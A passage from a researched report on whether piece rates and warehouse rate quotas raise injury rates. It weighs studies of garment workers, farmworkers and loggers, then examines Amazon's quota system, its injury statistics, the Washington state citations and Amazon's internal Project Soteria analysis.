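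Bender and colleagues dealt with differences they could not measure by using an instrument, which is something that makes piece rates more likely but has no other connection with injuries. They chose whether a job has precise quality standards, because employers are readier to pay by the piece when they can easily reject bad work. Piece rates still raised injuries under this method. But precise standards might themselves make a job safer or more dangerous, and Bender and colleagues admit that they could not fully check this. The result is also better evidence that piece rates do harm than of how much harm they do, because the size of the estimate is hard to believe. They report a "23.9 percentage increase" in injury, and if that means percentage points, it is larger than the 14.4% of all pieceworkers who reported any injury.

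The survey interviewed different people in 2000 and 2005, so researchers couldn't track what happened when a particular worker's pay changed. Bender and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of piece rates from the effect of the kind of person who chooses them.

### Mixed results from garment factories

Piece rates are now rare in American manufacturing but still common in garment factories in poorer countries. In *Pay Matters*, Davis (2016) used surveys of more than 5,000 workers in 109 Vietnamese factories between 2010 and 2014. She reports that workers on piece rates had worse physical and emotional health, with odds ratios of 1.38 to 1.81.

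The odds of a symptom are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For severe backache the ratio was 1.57. If 37% of hourly workers have backache, their odds are 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59. Multiplying by 1.57 gives 0.92, which corresponds to 48% of workers, and the difference between 37% and 48% would be large.

But these ratios apply only to the 8% of workers who earned partly by the piece and partly by the hour. Another 20% earned entirely by the piece, and their odds ratios for the same seven physical symptoms, including fatigue and hunger, ranged from 0.91 to 1.14. None differed reliably from 1, which means no difference. If piece rates tempt people to overwork, the workers paid entirely by the piece should have been worst off.

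A study led by Floriana Borino found the same pattern in the garment industry. According to the trade publication Just Style, full piece rates did no apparent harm but mixed pay did. Borino's explanation is that workers on mixed pay can't predict their wages or see how the employer calculates them, and some respond by working much harder. Davis also suggests uncertainty as a cause, and adds that supervisors who report each worker's output may demand something in return, including sex. Neither explanation is quite what Smith described. Davis's data are also on self-reported symptoms, and someone who worries about next week's wages may well have more headaches without doing any more work.

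Results from Cambodia look very different. Davis (2021), in *Piece Rate, Productivity, and Occupational Health in the Global Economy*, studied workers in 57 factories and found that piece rates multiplied the odds of injury by 5.87. This is the largest estimate for ordinary workplace injuries, and there are good reasons to distrust its size. Before any adjustment, 3.5% of pieceworkers and 2.2% of other workers said they were often or always injured, an odds ratio of only about 1.6. The larger figure adjusts for age, education, pay and other differences, but because many workers had not answered every question, it covers only 937 of the more than 2,600 who answered the one about injury. If about 2.8% of the 937 were injured this often, as in the full sample, the estimate depends on some 26 people, and a few different answers could change it a great deal.

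Pieceworkers in Cambodia were also more likely to go hungry. They did not differ reliably from their colleagues in backache, fatigue, dizziness, cough and most other complaints. Together, the two garment studies support Smith much less strongly than their headline figures suggest.

### Blood tests and heart rates

Physical measurements avoid relying on what people say about their own health. In the summer of 2014, Moyce, Mitchell and colleagues tested 283 farmworkers before and after a shift in the fields of California's Central Valley (*Heat strain, volume depletion and kidney function in California agricultural workers*, 2017). The workers gave blood, wore heart-rate monitors and swallowed a small sensor that recorded their body temperature.

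The researchers measured creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well. They counted a worker as having acute kidney injury if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 milligrams per deciliter, or to at least 1.5 times the morning level. By that standard, 35 workers developed acute kidney injury in a single day. The odds were 4.24 times as high for pieceworkers, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 11.5.

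When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, the link among men was no longer statistically reliable. Among women, the odds ratio was 103, with a range from 7 to 1,443. That estimate is of little use because only 13 women had a kidney injury and about 20 were on piece rates, but it does show that the overall result depends heavily on a small group.

Moyce, Armitage and colleagues returned the following summer and combined both years in *Acute kidney injury and workload in a sample of California agricultural workers* (2020). About 15% of the 471 workers in this larger sample had kidney injury, and the odds ratio for piece rates was 3.02. Roughly half of the workers came from the first summer, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

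The second study also measured exertion directly, using motion sensors worn on workers' belts. Workers with a heavier workload had more kidney injuries. But workload did not differ reliably between the two kinds of pay, and the link between piece rates and kidney injury remained after the researchers adjusted for workload. These results did not support the explanation that pieceworkers hurt their kidneys by working harder. However, the researchers measured workload by each person's hardest three minutes, so someone who works steadily through every break could have the same peak as someone who stops for water and shade.

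*Heat Stress and Determinants of Kidney Health Among Agricultural Workers* (Zhao, Leyva and colleagues, 2025), a review of 14 American papers, includes other evidence from Florida. In ferneries, which paid by the piece, 21% of workers had acute kidney injury in 2020 and 43% did by 2022. In plant nurseries, which paid by the hour, the figure stayed at about 11%. But ferneries and nurseries differ in more than how they pay, and piece rates can't by themselves explain the doubling, since the ferneries used them throughout. Another Florida study in the review found no link between how much people harvested in a shift and how dehydrated they became, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, that harvesting more makes workers more dehydrated.

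Studies of other outdoor workers measured exertion more directly. Bender and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which workers paid by the piece to clear brush worked much harder on the easier plots, where they could make money quickly, and their heart rates rose with the effort. In the Philippines, farmworkers on piece rates weighed less for their height than others who ate the same number of calories. Many of them were already thin, so their lower weight probably meant worse health.

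These measurements make it plausible that piece rates affect workers' bodies, but most cover one shift or one season, while Smith's claim was about ruin over several years. Acute kidney injury of this kind usually clears up within a day or two. Doctors suspect that repeated episodes can lead to chronic disease, and Moyce and colleagues mention the possibility, but nobody in the California studies followed the workers to find out.

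### When the pay changes

When a job's pay system changes, researchers have a better chance of separating the effect of pay from the effects of the job and the worker. Swedish loggers moved from piece rates to time wages. According to Bender and colleagues, Sundström-Frisk's study of the change (1984) found significantly higher accident rates under piece rates. Logging is dangerous under either system, so the danger of the job is unlikely to explain the difference. But other things may have changed in the same years. Better saws or protective clothing would also have made logging safer, and measuring their effect would require a comparison group of loggers who stayed on piece rates.

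*Performance Pay and Workplace Injury* (Artz and Heywood, 2015) is the most useful study on whether risk-takers account for the difference. It uses an American survey that followed the same people from 1988 to 2000. Artz and Heywood first made the usual comparison and found more injuries among people on piece rates and bonuses. They then used smoking as a rough sign of willingness to take risks, and an aptitude test as a sign of ability.

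They then compared each worker's years on piece rates or bonuses with the same worker's years without them. A reckless person is presumably reckless in both, so this comparison controls for a lasting taste for danger without measuring it. To rule out the effect of moving to a more dangerous firm, they also compared years in which a worker stayed with the same employer. Injury risk still rose substantially when manual workers went onto this kind of pay.

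This is good evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive. An employer may change someone's task along with their pay, and people can become more willing to take risks when they have a baby or a debt to pay off. Artz and Heywood also group bonuses with piece rates, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of piece rates.

DeVaro and Heywood (2017) took a similar approach with data on British workplaces from 2004 and 2011. They found more bone, muscle and joint problems where workplaces used individual performance pay, after allowing for lasting differences between workplaces. Absence through illness was also higher. These problems are closer to the slow damage Smith described than what most injury statistics measure, although a workplace can replace many of its staff in seven years.

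Dahl and Pierce linked Danish firms' pay records to their employees' prescriptions. After a company adopted performance pay, the number of employees on medication for anxiety or depression rose by 5.7%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Performance-based pay linked to employee mental health problems, study shows*. The starting rate was 5.2%, so this was about three more people in every thousand. The increase was strongest among older and low-performing workers. Dahl and Pierce did not claim to have proved that performance pay caused the increase, and a firm that changes its pay may be changing much else. Their study covers many kinds of performance pay, so it is only indirect evidence about piecework.

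### Injuries that never reach the figures

Pieceworkers seem more likely than hourly workers to hide injuries, so underreporting is unlikely to produce a false link between piece rates and injury. A pieceworker who spends 20 minutes with the nurse loses 20 minutes' earnings, while an hourly worker usually loses nothing. Under Taylor's differential piece rate, the visit could cost a pieceworker the higher rate on the whole day's work. Sick leave is also an unreliable measure of harm because, as Albæk and colleagues explain, performance pay may make people ill more often but also more reluctant to stay home.

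The healthy worker effect, which made Taylor's report on his yard laborers harder to interpret, applies here too. The European survey included only current workers, so it missed anyone who had died or could no longer work. In the Danish firms, low performers were more likely to quit after the pay changed.

Surveys could exaggerate the harm, because a worker who resents the pay may complain more about everything, including a sore back. This is a concern in the Vietnamese data, where the questions were about sadness and headaches as well as pain. However, a tendency to complain more can't explain a change in blood creatinine.

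Piece rates probably injure some manual workers who would have been safer on hourly pay. The best-supported estimate of the effect is about 5 percentage points, but it comes from a study that could not fully rule out selection. Artz and Heywood dealt with selection better, but they studied a mixture of piece rates and bonuses. The effect probably varies from place to place, and the Vietnamese results suggest that how an employer runs a piece-rate system can matter more than whether there is one.

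### Does higher pay make up for the risk?

Economists have usually regarded performance pay as good for both sides, because firms get more output and workers earn more (Andelic, Allan and colleagues, 2024, *Performance‐related pay, mental and physiological health*). This can be true even if piecework is more dangerous, because an employer whose workers can go elsewhere has to offer a piece rate high enough to cover the extra effort and risk. The part of the pay that covers the risk is called a compensating differential. Bender and colleagues stress that their results show only that pieceworkers are more likely to get hurt, not that they are worse off or less satisfied.

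The invented warehouse can show what this argument requires. Suppose that a picker now chooses her own rate and earns an extra cent for each item above 200 an hour. Over a year of 2,000 hours, every additional hundred items an hour brings her $2,000. Her yearly chance of injury follows the same curve as before, from 5% at 200 items to 7% at 300 and 13% at 400. An injury costs her $50,000 in treatment, lost wages and pain. (The sums leave out how tiring the work is.)

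| Rate (items an hour) | Extra pay | Extra expected loss from injury | Net gain | Net gain if she thinks an injury costs $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 400 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

The worker does best at 300. The manager who cared only about items picked would have chosen 400, but she takes her own health into account because she is the one who gets hurt. She runs a higher risk of injury at 300 than at 200 but comes out $1,000 ahead. She has accepted that extra risk, so it isn't a side effect in the strict sense.

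If she believes that an injury would cost only $25,000, she picks 400, expecting to gain $2,000, but gains nothing. So the defense of piece rates depends heavily on what workers know. A farmworker with acute kidney injury may feel no different from a colleague who is just tired. Smith's warning makes most sense as a claim about this kind of mistake, in which workers are paid the same week but the damage appears years later.

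Raising the piece rate to compensate workers for danger can also encourage them to take more risk. The workers Smith wrote about had generous piece rates. If the warehouse doubles the bonus to two cents an item, the picker comes out $3,000 ahead at 300 items and $4,000 ahead at 400, even with an injury correctly valued at $50,000, so she speeds up to 400. By her own reckoning she is better off than before, but injuries have risen from 7 to 13 per 100 workers. A flat danger allowance would have paid her for the risk without giving her a reason to take more of it.

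It is hard to establish whether real pieceworkers receive enough extra pay. Bender and colleagues sorted European workers' earnings into ten bands and found that pieceworkers were about half a band higher than other workers. They could not tell how much of the difference was for risk and how much was for harder work. They also could not settle this by checking whether injured workers earned more, because an injury tends to reduce later earnings.

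If the injury finding is even roughly right, the Cambodian pieceworkers seem to have taken on extra risk for almost no extra pay. They reported earning 60 cents a month more than their colleagues, on average wages of about $242, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Factory managers told Davis that yearly increases in the minimum wage had reduced the advantage of piecework. The minimum wage protected slower workers from very low pay, but as it rose, fast workers gained less from piece rates. Some managers still thought that skilled workers preferred piece rates, and one called them a "human right" because they let people earn more through their own effort.

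Even a worker who judges the risk perfectly doesn't bear the full cost of an injury. According to British government figures cited by Albæk and colleagues, new work injuries and illnesses cost £15 billion in 2017/18. The people who were hurt bore £8.6 billion, the government £3.4 billion and employers £3.0 billion. These figures cover every kind of job and pay, but they suggest that employers may bear only about a fifth of the cost of injuries that result from the pay system they choose. A tired truck driver can also injure people in other cars, who never agreed to the risk.

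Some employers have reason to reconsider piece rates. An American shoe manufacturer switched from piece rates to hourly pay, and its profits rose even though output per worker fell. Simulations by Freeman and Kleiner, who studied the firm, indicated that piece rates brought much higher costs for injury compensation, which may partly explain the rise in profits.

The warehouse let the picker slow down to 300, but many workers have no such choice. In Vietnam, 37% of the workers Davis studied had a daily or weekly production quota, and their odds of each physical symptom were 1.4 to 2 times those of workers without one. The Cambodian data showed no reliable link between quotas and injuries.

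## How do warehouse rate quotas work, and how often are workers hurt?

A rate quota punishes workers for falling behind, unlike a piece rate, which rewards them for speeding up. The best-documented quotas are those of Amazon, which employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 US warehouses. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) describes how the company manages these workers. The staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, who then chaired the health and labor committee, wrote the report.

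Sanders's staff interviewed 135 workers, and nearly 500 shared their experiences. These workers chose to come forward, so their experiences can show how the system works but not how often a typical worker gets hurt. Amazon called the staff's account "wrong on the facts" and said it used selective and outdated information. But much of what the staff reported about quotas comes from photographs of warehouse screens, internal documents and letters from Amazon's lawyers.

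### One picker's shift

The picker described here is a composite of workers from several warehouses. Robots bring tall shelving units to her station. When she scans her badge at the start of her shift, she may see the rate Amazon expects of her. In other warehouses, the rate is on a whiteboard or a manager announces it. Pickers in warehouses with these robots told the Senate staff that they had to pick up to 350 or 450 items an hour.

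The picker finds each item on the shelves, scans it, turns, and puts it in a bin. At 350 items an hour, she has 10.3 seconds for each one. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that comes to 3,150 items.

A timer on the worker's screen resets at every scan. Amazon calls the time between scans "takt time", a manufacturing term for the pace needed to meet demand. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, and another had to average seven. Time spent stretching, using the restroom or dealing with a broken machine counts toward the average.

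A quota is stricter when managers measure it over a shorter period. If the picker leaves for ten minutes, she can still reach 3,150 items over the shift by spending 10.1 seconds on each instead of 10.3, a difference she would barely notice. But to reach 350 items within that same hour, she would have only 8.6 seconds for each. Some managers check during the shift. One messaged a packer at her workstation that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour between 6 and 11 a.m. and ranked eighth out of 63.

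Amazon separately records "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. In December 2023 a worker in Washington State had 48 minutes recorded and explained that he had gone to the restroom several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

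Supervisors have targets too. A spreadsheet that a worker gave the Senate staff compares a warehouse's daily output and cost per package with its goals, and managers must explain any shortfall to their superiors. In at least several warehouses, junior managers have to find the slowest workers every shift and talk to them about their pace. One junior manager said that if her results were poor, her bosses would blame her for not doing enough of these "audits".

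Many workstations also have games with leaderboards, in which workers advance by working faster. Managers read in Amazon's auditing software that people who play become 20% more productive over time. Some warehouses have held contests with prizes for speed, even though company policy forbids gifts that encourage people to work faster.

Workers said they had to skip safety steps to keep up with the quota, such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy box. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the quota measures picking but not careful lifting, and workers have to fit both into the same ten seconds.

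### Ranking and write-ups

Each week, Amazon compares each worker's speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and an automated system can start the process. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal. The comparison covers entry-level workers who have worked at least 160 hours at a fulfillment center, a warehouse that stores goods and packs orders. Amazon told the Senate staff that it dismisses very few people this way.

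The rule may also be milder than it sounds. In 2020 it applied to people in the slowest 5% only if they worked at half the expected rate or less. The staff did not know whether Amazon still used that threshold. If it does, a picker with a target of 350 an hour would not get this kind of write-up for picking 180, although a manager may still talk to her.

Without such a threshold, a ranking puts more pressure on workers than a fixed task does. Taylor's laborers could stop worrying once they had loaded the required tonnage. In a group of 60 pickers, three are always in the slowest 5%, even if all 60 speed up by a tenth. A picker who works fast enough to leave the slowest 5% pushes someone else into it. The machinists at Midvale protected themselves by agreeing on a pace, but a ranking gives each worker a reason to break that kind of agreement.

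According to the Senate staff, working faster brings no bonus or better chance of promotion, so any pay for the extra risk must be part of the ordinary wage. Amazon says its regular full-time operations staff earn an average base wage of more than $23 an hour. Stock clerks and order fillers across the industry averaged $22.09 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* page. The difference is about 4%, and some of it may reflect a different mix of jobs.

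### Amazon's denial

Amazon told members of Congress in 2020 that it used "target performance expectations". In 2022 it said, "It's a misconception that Amazon has quotas. We do not." In 2023 it said that it did not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets, and in June 2024 that it had no "fixed quotas".

The denial of fixed quotas is defensible, because expected rates vary with the building, the job, the season and the number of packages, and the weekly system disciplines people for their rank rather than for missing a set number. The broader denial is much harder to accept. One worker photographed a whiteboard with expected rates of 250 an hour for packing small boxes and 600 for a machine that seals envelopes. Another photograph shows audit software in which a worker who shelves items is expected to know that the goal is 250 an hour. A worker who has to explain falling short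 of such a number has a quota in the ordinary sense, even if the number later changes.

### Injury rates from 2019 to 2025

American warehouses with at least 20 workers must report their recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid, to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year.

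| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All warehouses with 1,000 or more workers, including Amazon's | Warehouses not run by Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 | – |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 | – |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 | – |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 | about 4.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 6.2 | – | 3.7 |
| 2025 | about 5.3 | – | – |

The figures for Amazon and for large warehouses up to 2023 come from the Senate HELP Committee staff. The 2024 figures, and the 2023 figures for other companies' warehouses, come from the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver*, published in May 2025. The center is a coalition of unions that campaigns against Amazon's safety record, but it uses the numbers that Amazon and its competitors report to OSHA. The 2022 estimate for other warehouses is calculated from the center's earlier finding that Amazon's rate was 70% higher than theirs.

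The 2025 figure is also an estimate. Amazon reported in March 2026 that the rate at its US warehouses had fallen by 39% since 2019 and by 16% in the past year. The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025) gives Amazon's figure for 2019 as 8.7, slightly below the Senate staff's 9.0. A 39% fall from 8.7 gives 5.3, and a 16% fall from the union center's 2024 rate of 6.2 gives 5.2, so the two estimates for 2025 are close. If the rate at other warehouses stayed at 3.7, Amazon's was still about 40% higher in 2025.

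Fewer injury figures are available for named employers other than Amazon. In 2020 Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, meaning injuries that kept people off work or put them on restricted duties. The rate was 3.3 in the rest of the industry and 2.5 at Walmart, according to The Verge's *Amazon's serious injury rate at warehouses was still nearly double the rest*. Walmart's lower rate may partly reflect the type of work rather than a gentler pace, because moving whole pallets by forklift takes much less bending and reaching than picking single items.

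Strains and sprains from lifting, repeated movement or awkward postures made up about 57% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2024. The company's ergonomics policy describes such injuries as "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of the shift.

Injury rates vary widely among Amazon's warehouses. In 2023, one in Spokane, Washington, recorded 27 injuries per 100 workers, while nearly a third had rates no higher than the industry average. Company-wide practices can't explain that spread. Differences in goods, equipment, local managers, injury recording and work pace could all contribute, but Amazon has not published the pace at each site.

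### Why the two sides' figures differ

Amazon describes steady improvement in its injury rate and the union center describes failure, partly because they start from different years. Amazon usually counts from 2019, when the rate was 24% higher than in 2017. The center counts from 2020, the last full year before Amazon announced that it would halve the rate by 2025. The rate was lower in 2020 than in the years just before and after, so starting there makes later progress look smaller. The center found that the rate fell only about 10% from 2020 to 2024 across all of Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites.

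The choice of starting year matters less now than it did then, because a rate of 5.3 is roughly a fifth below the 2020 level and more than a quarter below the 2017 level. But by Amazon's own figures, its warehouses still missed the target of halving the rate, even measured from the 2019 peak.

The two sides also compare Amazon with different groups. EHS Today's *Is Amazon Hiding Its Injury Rate?* reports that Amazon measures itself against employers with more than 1,000 workers because they are similar to it. But the official average it uses covers individual buildings of that size, and in 2023 only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses were that large. Amazon also employed nearly 80% of the workers in such buildings, so the average largely reflected its own injury rate.

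Comparing Amazon's injury rate with an average that includes Amazon can understate the gap between Amazon and its competitors. Suppose Amazon has 80% of the workers and an injury rate of 6.5, while its competitors have a rate of 3.8. The combined average is then about 6.0, so Amazon's rate is 9% above the average but 71% above its competitors' rate.

The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, found an injury rate of 3.8 in 2023 at other companies' warehouses with more than 1,000 workers, compared with 6.5 at Amazon, according to The Nation (2024). Warehouse size therefore doesn't explain the gap. Amazon replied that the industry average was inaccurate because competitors report their injuries under different industry codes. If a rival files its most dangerous warehouses under another industry, its reported warehouse injury rate will be too low.

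In its reports for 2021, Amazon changed the industry codes of 393 sites from warehousing to courier services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the injury rate at 8.9 for couriers and messengers and 4.8 for warehousing, so a delivery station with a rate of 7 is above the warehousing rate but below the courier rate. The union center included these sites when it calculated Amazon's overall rates for 2021 and 2022. The change doesn't seem to have lowered Amazon's warehouse rate, at least in 2024, when the remaining warehouses had a rate of 6.2 and all the sites together had 6.0.

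Lastly, Amazon and the center emphasize different injuries. Amazon emphasizes those that keep people off work, which fell by 79% at its warehouses between 2019 and 2025. The center also counts light-duty injuries, after which people stay at work with restricted or different tasks. By its count, Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 elsewhere.

The center also stresses that 38% of Amazon's workers were at sites where the injury rate rose in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because injuries at a single site vary by chance. The rate would have risen at many sites even if Amazon had made all of them slightly safer.

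### If speed causes injuries, why has the rate fallen?

Amazon told EHS Today that its injury rate fell while its deliveries got faster, which it takes as evidence against its critics. It says it delivers faster by keeping products closer to customers and cutting steps along the way, not by pushing people harder.

A parcel can arrive a day earlier because it started 50 miles away instead of 500, so faster delivery doesn't show that pickers are working faster. But for the same reason, the falling injury rate is weak evidence about the effect of the hourly quota. To test that effect, researchers would need to know whether pickers handled more or fewer items an hour in 2025 than in 2019.

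The injury rate could also have fallen even if speed still caused as many injuries. In the invented warehouse, there were 13 injuries per 100 workers at 400 items an hour, five of which would have happened at any pace. If better workstations cut those five to two, the total would fall to 10, but speed would still cause eight. Amazon redesigned the workstations for one job in 2022 and expected the new ones to reduce the risk factors for back injuries by up to 53%. It says it has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019.

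Some of the decline may have causes outside Amazon. American private employers reported fewer injuries in 2025 for the third year in a row (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*), and the number was the lowest in more than 20 years (Claims Journal, *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003*, 2026). However, Amazon's injury rate fell between 2023 and 2024, while the rate at other companies' warehouses did not. Recorded injuries can also fall because clinics record fewer of the injuries that occur, which the Senate staff suspect happened at Amazon.

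The sharpest change in the table fits the critics' case better than Amazon's. Amazon's injury rate fell from 9.0 to 6.6 in 2020, when it paused discipline for slow work, and rose to 7.6 the next year. But the pandemic also changed much else in the warehouses, including how much time off people could take, so the yearly totals don't show how much of the drop came from the pause. Amazon examined speed and injury more directly in two internal studies, Projects Soteria and Elderwand.

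### What robots changed

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many injuries of each kind a warehouse has to begin with. If it has three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the percentages imply 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries with robots, so the total rises from 6 to 7.1. Robots would then appear to make the warehouse more dangerous when judged by the overall injury rate, but safer when judged only by severe injuries.

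Both changes have a plausible explanation. Without robots, pickers walk the aisles, climb and push carts, so they can fall or collide with a vehicle. When robots bring the shelves to them, pickers lose the walking that also rested their arms, and they repeat the same reach and turn for hours at a much higher rate.

Amazon chose which buildings got robots, so other differences between the buildings could affect the comparison. The company tends to use robots where it stores small items, while bulky goods go to other warehouses. A dropped television will probably injure a worker more severely than a dropped book, with or without robots. Newer buildings may also have better equipment and less experienced staff. Even if the robots caused the extra minor injuries, they changed workers' movements, walking and quotas at the same time, so the comparison can't show how many of those injuries a lower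 quota would have prevented. The comparison also covers only one company.

### Prime Day and the holidays

Amazon's busiest weeks roughly test how work pressure affects injuries, because orders surge while the buildings and most of the equipment stay the same. In 2024 the Strategic Organizing Center counted 770 serious injuries at Amazon's sites in the week before Prime Day, the company's summer sale, and 1,032 in the week of the sale. The count rose 21% with the October sale, from 655 to 792. The highest weekly count of the year was 1,043, in the week of Cyber Monday. For 2023, the center's *Same Day Injury* reported increases of up to 59% at peak times.

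These are counts of injuries, not rates. More people work during a sale, and they work longer, so injuries would rise even if each hour were as safe as before. Outsiders can't calculate a weekly rate because OSHA publishes hours worked only by the year. An extra ten-hour shift on top of a 40-hour week would add 25% to everyone's hours, which could account for most of the 34% jump in injuries at Prime Day. Additional staff could account for the rest.

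Amazon's internal records are stronger evidence. According to the center, Senate staff reviewed company documents in which the peak weeks had by far the highest weekly injury rates, so longer hours alone don't explain the surge. The documents also show that Amazon had filled only 71% of the jobs it needed for Prime Day in 2021. Fewer workers than planned handled the orders, and many were new or working overtime. Understaffing, inexperience and overtime can each cause injuries, and the munitions studies of the First World War had already linked long days to accidents. The peaks are therefore good evidence that heavy demand makes the work more dangerous, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from a faster pace and how much from workers being tired or untrained.

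### What workers report, and how soon they leave

Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for *Pain Points* (2023). Of these, 41% said they had been injured on the job at Amazon, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion.

The survey's 41% is consistent with an official rate of about 6.5 injuries per 100 workers a year. Gutelius and Pinto asked about a worker's whole time at the company, and people also count injuries that never reach the official log, such as a sore wrist treated with ice at home. But people in pain may be more likely to answer a survey about working conditions, and it is hard to say how unusual Amazon is without asking workers at other warehouses the same questions. The survey is more useful as a sign of how much discomfort the recordable rate leaves out.

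It also reached only people who still worked there, and Amazon's workers leave quickly. In *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021), Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford of the *New York Times* reported that before the pandemic Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150% a year. At that rate, a warehouse with 100 jobs employs about 250 different people in a year. Turnover may have changed since then.

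Turnover this high affects the recorded injury rate in two opposite ways. New workers tend to get hurt more often because they don't yet know the job, so some of Amazon's high rate may come from inexperience rather than pace. But Amazon's log is unlikely to include injuries that develop slowly and appear only after a worker has left. One worker in Indiana told the Senate staff that the company's approach was to "get you in, wear you out, get you out". The turnover figure is consistent with that description, but also with most people leaving for better pay or an easier commute.

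As at Bethlehem, a firm that expects to replace its workers soon anyway has little financial reason to protect their long-term health.

### The Washington citations

Washington State tried to prove at a legal hearing that Amazon's pace of work was a hazard. Its Department of Labor and Industries issued four citations over warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. The department blamed repetitive movements and fast work, and accused Amazon of willfully neglecting safety.

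Amazon appealed to the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, the state body that hears such disputes, and asked it to pause the required fixes during the appeal. The regulator, the Washington Department of Labor and Industries, objected to the pause in its *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement* (2023). In a related lawsuit, specialists in ergonomics and occupational medicine who had visited one of the warehouses in January 2022 gave evidence in the *Declaration of Drs. Harrison Rempel Adamson in Amazon v Sacks* (2023).

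After a hearing that lasted about a year, Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled for Amazon in July 2024. Before the board released the text of his decision, Amazon said he had found too little evidence that the pace in its warehouses was hazardous (Insurance Journal, 2024). A retail trade group later wrote that Pfeifer considered Amazon's safety programs robust and found no substantial link between the high injury rates and the specific jobs in the citations (Washington Retail, *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe*, 2024).

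In October 2024 the board upheld the dismissal of all four citations. It concluded that Amazon had not created a dangerous environment or increased its workers' risk of injury, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

The ruling deserves considerable weight because both sides could present experts and challenge each other's witnesses for months, which nobody could do with the Senate staff's interviews. It also exposed a weakness in the case against quotas. A high injury rate for a whole company or building doesn't show that a particular job is dangerous, much less that its speed is the reason. But the judge was deciding only whether the state had proved its case about certain jobs at three locations, not how many injuries a slower pace would prevent across Amazon's network.

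HR Grapevine's *Courtroom win for Amazon over safety, but Superior Court appeal coming* (2024) reported that the case would go to a higher court. No decision on that appeal seems to have been reported by December 2026, so the board's dismissal is the latest known ruling.

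## What did Amazon's own studies of speed and injury find?

The staff of the Senate HELP Committee learned of two internal Amazon studies of injuries, Project Soteria and Project Elderwand, when an Amazon employee testified about them during the Washington hearing. The staff asked for the exhibits by name, and Amazon gave them eight internal documents but no emails or messages. The staff's account doesn't always match what Amazon's analysts wrote in two of Project Soteria's papers, from August and October 2020, which the committee reprints in *Appendix C*.

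### A sudden drop in injuries

In spring 2020, injuries at Amazon's North American fulfillment centers fell quickly. The recordable injury rate averaged 7.2 in the first 11 weeks of the year and 5.4 over the next 29. The total rate, which also counts injuries that need only first aid, fell from 30.4 to 21.5. In May, Amazon formed the Soteria team, which included two Ohio State professors who specialized in musculoskeletal disorders, to find out why and suggest how to keep injuries down. The team analyzed 28 weeks of records on 422,895 workers, with 42 variables ranging from age to the weight each person lifted.

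The pandemic created a kind of natural experiment, in which researchers can observe what happens after an outside event changes people's conditions. Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in early March, and on March 18 it stopped writing workers up for slow work or mistakes. If disciplining workers over speed causes injuries, injuries should have fallen after these changes.

However, Amazon made many other changes in the same eight weeks. It allowed unlimited unpaid time off from March 6 and raised pay by $2 an hour from March 15. In April it imposed social distancing, closed its first-aid rooms and sent medical staff to workers' stations instead. It also announced 175,000 new jobs.

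The team used a statistical model to separate these effects and estimated that unlimited time off helped most, followed by the closing of the first-aid rooms and then the pause in write-ups. Higher pay made almost no difference. The team suspected, however, that closing the rooms had mainly stopped people from reporting minor aches, so some of the drop in injuries may have been only a drop in reports. The ranking also depends heavily on the model, because the time-off policy and the pause began just 12 days apart.

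### Write-ups, fear and time off

At warehouses with robots, workers with no write-ups had a 0.51% chance of injury. The chance was 1.02% after a first written warning for slow work and 1.2% after a second or final one.

The team suggested that the cause of the injuries among warned workers was stress and fear of dismissal "rather than ADAPT's effect on an associate's rate/speed". (ADAPT is the system that issues the warnings.) Warnings about quality were followed by a similar risk, 1.1%, even though a worker warned about mistakes should, if anything, slow down. The Senate HELP Committee staff quoted the part about stress and fear but left out the rest of the sentence. They then wrote that workers had confirmed the hypothesis by describing how fear made them work faster. Those workers may well be right, but the team had proposed a different explanation.

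Workers may have received warnings because they were already hurt, so the warnings may not have caused the injuries. For example, a picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a warning for it and report the injury a week later.

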